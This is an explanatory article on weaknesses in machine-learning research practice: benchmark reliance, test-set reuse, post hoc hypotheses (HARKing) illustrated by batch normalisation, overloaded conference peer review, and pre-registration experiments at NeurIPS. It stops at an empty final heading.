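# Post hoc hypotheses, leaderboard chasing and weak peer review in machine learning research

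## How machine-learning research is tested, published and reviewed

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A typical paper proposes a method and reports its score on a standard test. People in the field have long complained that authors invent explanations after seeing their results, that they care more about ranking high on the standard tests than about understanding, and that peer review is inconsistent and overloaded.

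### Test sets and benchmarks

Suppose a research group wants a program that reads handwritten digits. It has 10,000 small images, each labelled with the correct digit from 0 to 9. The program learns from 8,000 of them, the *training set*. The group will usually train several versions with different designs or settings. A program can score well on the training images by memorising them, so the group compares the versions on 1,000 other images, the *validation set*. The winner's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because the group picked whichever version happened to suit those images. To correct for this, the group tests the winner on the last 1,000 images, the *test set*, which nobody must use until every choice is final. Say the chosen version reads 956 of them correctly, an accuracy of 95.6%.

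To interpret that number, the group runs an existing method, the *baseline*, on the same test images. The baseline gets 950 right. The effort the group spent on the baseline matters, because a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. If no published method has beaten 95.6% on this test, the group can claim the "state of the art", which means the best published result.

A task and dataset become a *benchmark* when many groups adopt them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists a benchmark's four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation data, a scoring rule, and a public *leaderboard* that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits on which researchers tried out new techniques for years. Current methods score about 99.87% on it, and the field regards it as solved.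 The paper also cites the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarking the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that researchers largely have to justify a new algorithm by showing that it outperforms the state of the art.

A test score is a statistical estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the measured error of a model f as R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the error found by comparing the model's answer f(xᵢ) with the correct label yᵢ, averaged over n test examples. Researchers want to know the expected error R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the data that the same source could produce. The measured error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

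The digit example has hardly enough test images. An accuracy of 95% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is more than the 0.6 points separating the new method from the baseline. Testing both on the same images removes some of the luck, but a difference of six images is still weak evidence. Training also involves random choices. A number called the *random seed* fixes these choices, so changing the seed changes the score. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites several studies in which this variation was large enough to obscure the reported gains.

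If a group sees its test score, adjusts the model and tests again, the model is no longer independent of the test data. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this dependence does not always spoil the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error considerably, so researchers need more test data for the same confidence. Even a sound estimate applies to only one dataset. Claiming progress in general image recognition from a high score on MNIST requires further assumptions, which benchmark papers seldom state.

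### Shared tasks in speech research

The habit of competing on shared data comes largely from American research on speech and language. Before it took hold, researchers in the field showed small demonstrations, and their funders judged them by the impression they made. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a set of interviews with language researchers, quotes one veteran, who recalled the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?"

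John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, according to Liberman (2010) in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech researcher. In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that its practitioners attracted money by glamour and deceit, and built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Most American companies and universities then limited themselves to very small problems or left the field.

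From 1972 onwards, Jelinek's group at IBM got around the objection by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, with a scoring rule that a computer could apply. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and adopted the same idea. His programme had research groups, as well as algorithms, compete with each other.

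The first of these tests took place in March 1987, under rules that Pallett (1987) wrote for the National Bureau of Standards in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. The task was to transcribe spoken questions about a naval fleet, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" (Jelinek, 2009, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). Texas Instruments recorded people reading such sentences, and the organisers set aside about half the recordings for training. The organisers had planned on 1,200 test recordings for each type of system but settled for 100 because processing took so long. For systems meant to understand any speaker, these came from ten people reading ten sentences each. The two contestants, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, received the test recordings in the last week of February. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every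 word right and added none. Visitors to both sites also read sentences aloud and waited while the systems processed them. The systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour.

The rules forbade contestants to tune their systems by running them repeatedly on the test material, but allowed repeated runs to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm. Pallett conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material" and limited how useful the recordings would be later. The recordings were new to the systems, but both contestants already had the full list of sentences from which the organisers drew the test, and in some cases they had fitted their grammars to it.

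Liberman writes that researchers at first complained that frequent testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but its advantages soon won them over. A newcomer could enter the field with a ready-made problem and the data to work on it. Groups could compare results directly. DARPA could defend its budget with evidence of gradual progress, and it kept funding the work for decades without any single spectacular product to point to. Because a program did the scoring, testing took little enough effort to do often. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church on this last point. Church calls the resulting style of work hill climbing, in which researchers try a change, measure it, and keep it if the score goes up. Liberman credits many such small steps, none of them a major breakthrough, with making speech recognition and machine translation usable by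 2010.

Machine learning as a whole took up the practice at about the same time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces it to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. The most striking result in its favour came from biology. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for models that predict the structure of proteins. The models had far outperformed all earlier methods in a prediction contest that has run since 1994. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the award as the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

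### Conferences as final publication

In computer science, a conference paper counts as the publication, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes computer science conferences as a "terminal publication venue", where reviewers read full papers rather than abstracts and researchers often rate an acceptance as highly as a journal article or higher. Machine learning also has respected journals, which review papers all year round, but researchers who publish in them still want a place at the conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 papers that three journals had already accepted and that would now be presented at the conference for more visibility.

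Publishing at conferences ties research to their schedules. A journal editor can ask for another experiment and wait six months for it, but a conference has to accept or reject a paper by a fixed date. NeurIPS also forbids authors to submit a paper to another conference or journal while it is under review, so a rejection can delay publication by most of half a year.

### One paper's path through review

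A paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 follows the usual sequence. *Call For Papers 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers, with decisions to be announced on 24 September. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) sets the other rules. The paper may run to nine pages plus references and appendices, and it comes with a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. It must not reveal who wrote it, although the authors may post a version under their own names elsewhere. The organisers may turn down a paper without full review, known as *desk rejection*, if it breaks the rules on anonymity or format.

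Next, the organisers assign reviewers, who are other researchers, many with their own papers under review at the same conference. ICML requires qualified authors to review, a policy it calls *reciprocal reviewing*. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and matching software combines the bids with information on their expertise and conflicts of interest. Authors and reviewers can abuse bidding by colluding to be assigned each other's papers. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs report that they relied less on bids and more on the software after evidence of such collusion. They suspect that this introduced a different kind of error.

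A paper normally gets three or four reviews, each with written comments and a score. An *area chair*, a more senior researcher who looks after a batch of papers (about 13 on average at NeurIPS in 2025), checks the reviews and writes an assessment called a meta-review. The authors read all this and reply, with a limit of 10,000 characters per review. They may report new results in the reply but may not revise the paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and afterward the reviewers and area chair discuss it privately. The 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion.

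The area chair makes the initial decision with guidance from a senior area chair, and the programme chairs, who run the whole process, make the final one, according to NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025). Decisions can go against the reviewers' scores. In 2025 the programme chairs often accepted papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers, and they rejected some highly rated papers in which an area chair had found serious faults that the reviewers had missed. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, at least one of them registers for the conference, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews without the reviewers' names. If it is rejected, they can revise it and submit it to another conference.

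### Growth in submissions

This system now handles far more papers than it did a few years ago. According to its programme chairs, NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, and accepted 5,290 (24.5%) of those submitted in 2025. ICML has grown faster, from 6,538 submissions in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. Paper Copilot's *ICML Statistics*, an unofficial tally, lists 9,653 for 2024 and 12,107 for 2025, so submissions roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. The 2026 total includes 743 position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of presenting new technical results. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 6,552 acceptances, about 27%.

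ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026. Three reviews per submission would have meant about 74,000 reviews, or a little over four per reviewer, and four per submission would have meant five and a half per reviewer. Finding reviewers who know the subject may be a bigger problem than the workload. The NeurIPS chairs say that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs, and that some new topics have grown faster than the supply of experts. They were still satisfied that their decisions matched the standard of earlier years, and they denied rejecting good papers for lack of space, since they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. Conferences have measured how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, and a later section gives the results.

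### Three criticisms and a common incentive

The first complaint is that researchers try many things, find one that works, and write the paper as if a hypothesis had led them to it. Psychologists named this practice HARKing, for hypothesising after the results are known. Critics of leaderboard chasing object that a higher score has become an end in itself, even when no one can say why the method works or whether it would work on other data. The complaint about peer review is that too few qualified people review too many papers, so a decision depends heavily on who happens to review the paper.

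All of this stems partly from what researchers need for their careers. Peer review affects jobs and funding as well as recognition, as Kim and colleagues note. The surest way to pass it is with a positive result and a high score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who study the sociology of the field, as saying that if only a state-of-the-art score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A method that failed for an interesting reason is harder to publish. NeurIPS has a category for negative results but warns authors to expect a high bar. Tired reviewers probably add to the pressure, since a bold number at the bottom of a column takes less time to judge than an argument.

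Not everyone accepts this criticism of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt remarks that researchers "cherish a good tradition of lamenting" the faults of benchmarks, and tries to explain why benchmarks have worked as well as they have.

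## Batch normalisation and explanations written after the result

### What HARKing is

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined the practice as passing off a *post hoc* hypothesis, suggested or shaped by the results, as an *a priori* one. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) notes that leaving out a failed hypothesis also counts. Kerr presented survey data suggesting that at least some forms were common and that most people disapproved of them, but conceded that it was hard to say whether the costs exceeded the benefits.

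Suppose a group tries 20 changes to a program. None of them helps, but each has a 5% chance of looking like a clear improvement through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the group thinks of a reason why it should work, then writes a paper that predicts the improvement and reports it. The prediction could not have failed, because the group made it to fit the result, but readers believe it passed a test. Testing the hypothesis would require new data.

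*Exploratory* research looks for hypotheses, and *confirmatory* research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. HARKing presents exploratory work as confirmatory. If a research group tested its change again on new data, it would learn whether the improvement was luck, but not whether its explanation was right. For that it would need an experiment in which its explanation predicts something that rival explanations do not. In the best-known case in machine learning, batch normalisation, the improvement was real but the explanation was probably wrong.

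### Batch normalisation and the 2015 explanation

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and passes the results to the next. At each training step, the program measures the network's error, called the *loss*, on a small batch of examples. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The *learning rate* sets how far they move.

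Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, two researchers at Google, added an operation inside the network. For each number that a layer computes, it takes the values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance in the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four images give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then outputs y = γx̂ + β. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the normalisation if that works better.

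With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Several such networks combined beat the best published result on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 4.8%. (An error means that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.) *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a later talk by Ioffe, reports that batch normalisation cut training time from about a month to fifteen days, and to three days once the group raised the learning rate.

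Ioffe and Szegedy argued that each layer must keep adjusting to a new distribution of inputs, because the weights of earlier layers change at every step. They called this change in distribution "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it. The idea had some support. Researchers had long known that a network trains faster on input data rescaled to have a mean of zero and equal variances, and it was reasonable to expect the same of the inputs to each inner layer. The paper also described how drifting inputs could slow learning. Some layers apply an S-shaped function that is nearly flat for large positive or negative inputs, and the gradient almost vanishes if the inputs drift into the flat parts.

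### The "alchemy" speech

In December 2017, NIPS (now NeurIPS) gave its Test of Time award to a paper by Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi told the audience (Synced, 2017). He gave batch normalisation as one example of a method that researchers relied on but did not understand.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wrote that they mainly wanted better experiments, although many listeners had taken the speech as a demand for more theory. They complained that experimental work had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", and asked for controlled experiments like those physicists use to explain a puzzling system. They also admitted that Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped a sentence saying that batch normalisation "works amazingly well in practice".

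Yann LeCun of Facebook, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Machine-learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would converge on a solution, even though the networks worked well in many situations.

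The history is a good argument against making researchers wait for a theory before they publish a method. Rahimi and Recht had not asked for that, and said they wanted more justification, "not less invention". LeCun's argument also does not excuse a paper that offers a theory without testing it. Ioffe and Szegedy could have published the same method and results and said they did not know why the method worked.

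### Testing the explanation

Five months after the speech, a group at MIT published the kind of experiment that Rahimi and Recht had asked for. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. The network trained much faster with batch normalisation and reached a test accuracy of 83%, compared with 80% without it. But when they plotted the inputs to individual layers during training, the distributions looked about equally stable in both networks.

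They then made the inputs unstable on purpose by adding random noise to every value after each batch normalisation layer. The noise had a mean other than zero and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every training step. If batch normalisation worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have cancelled the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without batch normalisation, even though the latter had more stable inputs.

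The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all. So unstable inputs can do serious harm, and the experiment does not rule out internal covariate shift. But it is strong evidence against the claim that batch normalisation helps *because* it keeps the inputs stable.

A defender could reply that the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a broader definition, based on how much a layer's task changes when the earlier layers change. For layer i at step t, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, and let G′ be the same gradient, on the same batch, after all the earlier layers have updated. The shift is the distance between them, ‖G − G′‖, which is zero if the earlier layers' updates do not change the gradient.

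By this measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much internal covariate shift as networks without it, and often more. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network with only linear operations. Without batch normalisation, the shift was close to zero throughout training. With it, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

### The smoothness explanation

Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation works by making the loss landscape smoother. In this landscape, the loss is the height of the ground and the weights are the position. The gradient gives the slope only at the current position. On rough ground the slope may be quite different a short distance away, so the program has to take small steps. On smoother ground the slope changes more gradually, so the program can take longer steps by using a higher learning rate.

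To check this, they stopped at various points in training, moved along the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less in the network with batch normalisation. They also proved a bound for a single batch normalisation layer added to a network at one step of training:

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²)

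L is the loss without the added layer and L̂ is the loss with it. The gradients ∇ are taken with respect to one output of the layer before the added one, over a batch of m examples. That output has standard deviation σ and normalised values ŷ, and the angle brackets stand for sums of products over the batch. Both subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound. If γ is no larger than σ, the gradient is no larger with batch normalisation than without it, and the loss changes less abruptly.

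The new explanation also came after the result, since researchers already knew that batch normalisation worked. But Santurkar and colleagues tested it in a way that could have proved it wrong. They built other normalisation methods, which divide by different measures of the size of the values and do not keep the distribution of inputs stable. The inputs shifted more with these methods than with no normalisation. The methods also smoothed the landscape, and they sped up training about as much as batch normalisation did, whereas the explanation based on stable inputs would have predicted slower training.

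*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the experiments as strong evidence against the original explanation, but attributes the speed-up to the way batch normalisation separates the length of a layer's weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each on its own. In July 2025 ICML gave Ioffe and Szegedy's paper its Test of Time award. Ioffe titled the award talk "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected" and spent part of it on later research into why the method works. Szegedy no longer believes the original explanation, according to the episode description of a podcast interview on Audible, *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*.

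### Whether the explanation came first

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses batch normalisation as its main example of speculation presented as explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that the 2015 paper reads like a statement of technical facts but never specifies how to measure the change in distribution that supposedly makes training hard, so its central claim is too vague to be true or false. Other researchers repeated the claim, and one later paper called it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train. More than 6,000 papers had cited the 2015 paper by the time Santurkar and colleagues tested the idea.

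None of this proves that the 2015 paper is a case of HARKing. Ioffe and Szegedy may have worried about shifting inputs first and designed batch normalisation to deal with them, as their paper presents it, or they may have found that normalising helped and looked for a reason afterwards. An outsider cannot tell which happened, because the published paper would look the same either way.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not accuse anyone of misconduct. They took some examples from their own papers, chose others from established researchers who could respond, and thanked Ioffe for comments on a draft. They suspected that good results make authors and reviewers lenient about the accompanying explanations. They advised researchers to label speculation as such, and praised the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That paper compares dropout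 to sexual reproduction, but does so in a section headed "Motivation", which separates the comparison from the findings.

Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft objected that a fast and untidy literature may make more progress than a careful one. The two conceded that the objection had some merit. The 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. The experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. But Lipton and Steinhardt replied that in many cases better practice would take only a few more days of experiments and some more careful writing. That seems right for labelling a guess as a guess, which takes no extra work, but testing the guess can take a good deal of work, as the MIT paper shows.

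### Grad student descent

Batch normalisation at least came with an argument from earlier research. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a way of working in which there may be no hypothesis until the end. It calls this "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard training method. A supervisor gives several graduate students an existing network to improve. The students change its design or settings by trial and error and measure the score each time. When a change helps a little, they try more like it. They stop when the result is good enough to publish, and then "an explanation is forged".

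Trial and error is honest and has produced many useful methods, but it is dishonest to make up an explanation afterwards and present it as the original hypothesis. The problem is worse if the students reuse the same data throughout and never run a final test on untouched examples, which Gencoglu and colleagues say happens often. The score is then too high, and the explanation for it is still a guess. They suggest that reviewers judge a paper on its hypothesis and planned experiments before anyone has run them. Software can now try out network designs in place of students, but they doubt this would help, because the resulting systems are so complicated that it becomes harder to work out which part produced the gain.

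A researcher can also choose the question after seeing the score. Suppose the researcher wants to predict how far posts will spread on social media, where only one post in a hundred spreads widely. If the task is to predict whether a post will spread widely, the problem looks almost solved, because a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. If the task is a regression, predicting how far each post will spread, the predictions might account for less than half of the variation between posts.

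Both results would be correct, but they would give opposite impressions of how predictable social media is. A researcher who tries both versions and publishes only the yes/no result has not made up a hypothesis or reported a false number. Readers could notice the problem only if they thought to ask what else the researcher had tried.

### Rubin's defence of late hypotheses

Rubin, a psychologist, argues that critics have misunderstood most of the supposed harms of HARKing or blamed it for the effects of other practices. In Rubin's example, a researcher has some students eat an apple every day for a week while others eat none, then measures various outcomes. The apple eaters are in a better mood. The researcher searches the literature and finds a theory that vitamin C improves mood, and evidence that apples contain a lot of it. The researcher then writes a paper that presents "eating apples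 improves mood" as a prediction.

According to Rubin, this misleads readers about the date of the hypothesis but not about its merits. Readers can use earlier theory and evidence to judge how plausible the hypothesis was without the new result, then let the result raise or lower their confidence. This counts the result only once, whereas it would be counted twice if the hypothesis had no other support. Kerr had considered this argument and doubted that people who know a result can fairly judge how likely it seemed before. Rubin answers that hindsight may distort what researchers privately believe, but readers can check the reasoning they publish.

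Rubin is right that the date of a hypothesis does not make it true or false. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation would have failed the MIT tests even if they had written it down years before the first experiment. But Rubin's defence of post hoc hypotheses depends on readers noticing weak reasoning. Thousands of papers cited the original paper, and some repeated its explanation as settled, before anyone published a thorough test.

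Another weakness of the apple example is that the researcher measured many outcomes and wrote about only one. If there were 20, luck alone could easily have produced an improvement in one of them, however sensible the explanation about vitamin C. Rubin treats undisclosed testing as a separate offence from HARKing, and expects open data and materials to help expose it. In practice, HARKing tends to hide undisclosed testing, since readers have no reason to ask about other attempts when researchers claim to have predicted their result. Open data helps less in machine learning than Rubin hopes, because researchers often publish the code for the version that worked but seldom the record of the versions that did not.

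### Calling the work exploratory

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, offer a more practical answer. They argue that most experimental work in the field is exploratory and that researchers wrongly present it as confirmatory. Researchers who introduce a method and show it beating others have usually chosen the datasets, know their own method better than the competing ones, and want it to win, so their comparison is a weaker test than it appears. They cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the datasets, the scoring rule and the way of averaging.

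Herrmann and colleagues blame a general lack of awareness more than deliberate misconduct. They want conferences to welcome papers that explore a phenomenon without claiming a new record. They also want more confirmatory studies, meaning replications and comparisons by people with no stake in the outcome, who fix the datasets and tasks beforehand. They warn against simply adding significance tests, which cannot make up for a badly designed experiment. The confirmatory studies they propose would still be rough, because nobody has defined the population of datasets to which a result should apply.

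Unlike Rubin's argument, this one gives authors something to do differently. They could write "we tried many variants, this one worked, and here is our guess as to why", which would mislead nobody. But they have little reason to do so. Herrmann and colleagues report that reviewers reject exploratory work for lack of novelty, and Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers feel they must accept papers with strong results regardless of the explanation. Admitting to a guess is therefore riskier for an author than sounding confident.

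### How common the practice is

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often machine-learning researchers present hypotheses formed after seeing their results as if they had formed them beforehand (HARKing). Kerr's survey data come from outside the field. Gencoglu and colleagues offer examples and an argument but no count. Herrmann and colleagues list many published results that later studies could not confirm, but say nobody knows what share of the literature these make up. Even that share would be a poor measure of HARKing, because a result can hold up while its explanation fails, as happened with batch normalisation. Counting cases would require dated records of what researchers expected before they ran their experiments, which few researchers keep outside pre-registered studies.

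## The pre-registration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021

Researchers *pre-register* a study by publishing a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they run it. Readers can then check whether a hypothesis came before the result or after it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to parapsychology, where the editor of a new journal introduced it in the 1970s to make experiments more rigorous. Psychology, medicine and economics have since adopted it widely. In machine learning, a computer-vision conference hosted a small trial in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted larger ones in 2020 and 2021.

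### Review before results

The NeurIPS workshops combined pre-registration with peer review. *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' website for the 2021 workshop, describes that year's process. By 19 September, authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, with no experimental results. They had to argue from theory or published evidence that their idea was worth testing, and describe the experiments that would test it. Reviewers judged whether those experiments could support or refute the hypothesis. The organisers announced their decisions on 22 October, and the authors presented their proposals at the December workshop.

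Researchers with accepted proposals then had until early May 2022 to run the experiments and submit a full paper. In this second round of review, the organisers wanted to check that they had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments. A failed prediction was no reason to reject the paper. Journals in other fields call this format a *registered report*. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced it in 2013.

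In *The pre-registration experiment*, NeurIPS's summary of the 2020 workshop, the organisers objected to using performance as a stand-in for scientific progress, though not to benchmarks themselves. Because journals and conferences seldom reward negative results, researchers leave them out, and other groups waste time repeating the same failures. According to the 2021 website, authors also sometimes feel obliged to add unrelated improvements to an idea until it beats the state of the art, which makes the idea itself hard to assess.

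PMLR's volume of finished papers from the first workshop, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), lists 23 papers besides the preface. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, and a second volume followed in 2022. At least one abstract in the second volume was not updated after the experiments. In the abstract of *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence (2022) still introduce the work with "This proposal aims to study" and mention no findings.

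### Predictions and results

A change to an image too small for a person to see can make a neural network misread it. Liu, Li and Chen (2020), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, asked whether the cerebellum, a part of the brain that learns movements, has the same weakness. They built a network modelled on a rat's cerebellum and predicted that three features would protect it: its great width, its sparse connections, and a lasting weakening of some connections after heavy use. They explained that either outcome would be useful, because engineers could copy the features if they helped, and neuroscientists could try to fool real brains if they didn't.

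The prediction mostly failed. The full model classified 96% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly. Its accuracy under the more advanced of two attacks was 56% when the changes to the images were small and 5% when they were larger. A version without the sparse connections and the weakening scored 15% and 1%. The features therefore helped against small changes, but Liu and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum is probably vulnerable to such attacks too.

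Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the network processing one image at a time instead of 50, and accuracy under the same attack rose to 95% for small changes and 48% for larger ones. They reported these numbers in an appendix because the experiment was not in their plan and they suspected that they had not tuned the attack properly for it. They had also skipped a planned check for false robustness because they had found little robustness to check, although the result in the appendix needed it.

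Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) reported a clearer failure in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*. They worked with networks whose connections change strength during use, according to learned rules. In earlier work by two of them, every connection had its own rule. They now predicted that networks would adapt better to new situations if the connections had to share a small number of rules, by analogy with the genome, which holds far too little information to specify all of a brain's wiring.

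To test this, they planned to train simulated four-legged walkers on four variations of a body and test them on a fifth, with longer front legs. Networks with one rule per connection scored 928 for distance on the standard body and 364 on the unfamiliar one. Networks with shared rules hardly moved, scoring between −1 and 3 on the standard body. Because they had not learned to walk, the experiment could not show how well they would adapt.

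Palm and colleagues then departed from their plan to find out what had gone wrong, and reported this work under the heading "Post-hoc analysis". They changed the learning rate, the number of rules and the starting values, none of which helped. A different training algorithm raised the score to 555, still far below 928. They wrote that the results "do not support our initial hypothesis", but also pointed to a parallel study that had succeeded by starting with one rule per connection and gradually merging similar ones. Their training method was probably at fault, and the idea may still be right. A reader can tell which experiments they had planned and which they thought of later, which is impossible with the 2015 paper on batch normalisation.

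Pre-registration did not stop authors from chasing records. Gordon and Parde (2020), in *Latent Neural Differential Equations for Video Generation*, used a differential equation to control how generated videos change over time. They announced a new state of the art, with a score of 15.20 against a published record of 13.62. But the older model they had modified scored 15.06 when they retrained it, and the scores they measured for the two models each had a standard deviation of about 0.25. Nearly all of the gain over the record therefore came from something other than the differential equation. The older model did slightly better on a second measure of quality. Readers can at least see this, because the plan committed Gordon and Parde to reporting both models on both measures.

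One negative result from the 2020 volume supports the organisers' argument for publishing failures. Owen Lockwood and Mei Si tested 12 designs for part-quantum, part-conventional networks on two Atari video games. According to *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none learned to play at all, and Lockwood and Si blamed the networks' small size, about 10,000 adjustable parameters compared with a million in the conventional network. *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) later reported a hybrid that solved the game Pong, though it showed no advantage over a conventional network. Its designers knew of an earlier finding that such hybrids could not learn Atari games, and contrasted their result with it.

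### A template in two phases

Machine learning is short of the reviewers that registered reports need, but a plain pre-registration only requires someone to time-stamp a document. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a two-part pre-registration form, because researchers building a predictive model cannot know at the start which model will work best.

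Researchers fill in phase A before any training. They state the question, the outcome they want to predict, the information they will use to predict it, how they will construct and filter the training and test data, how they will measure success and which baselines they will use. They may look at the data beforehand, for example to find missing values, but not at how the outcome relates to anything else. This stops them from choosing the question after seeing the score, as happens in the earlier example of social media posts.

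Then they train and compare as many models as they like. After choosing one, and before touching the test set, they fill in phase B, where they record the method, its settings and random seeds, any further analyses they intend to run, and whether they have ever accessed the test data. They also declare any changes to phase A. Hofman and colleagues allow such changes because training often reveals unforeseen problems, and readers can judge whether a change matters.

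Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students in 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Several had to choose between predicting categories and predicting a number, and the researchers had to remind more than one to commit before training. They thought that without the form, several would have tried both and kept whichever scored better. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the mean because of the form.

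The researchers also asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described steps such as shrinking the model or changing its settings and then retesting, which would bias the estimate unless they reported it. Two of these three also wanted to be able to keep updating the plan, which defeats its purpose. Five of the six saw some benefit in the form but worried about the time it takes and losing flexibility.

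The study is weak evidence that the form improves research, because it had no comparison group and the form's designers were on the call to correct the students. It is better evidence of the problem, since half of the students, all trained in machine learning, proposed reusing a test set during interviews about how to avoid doing so.

### Objections and replies

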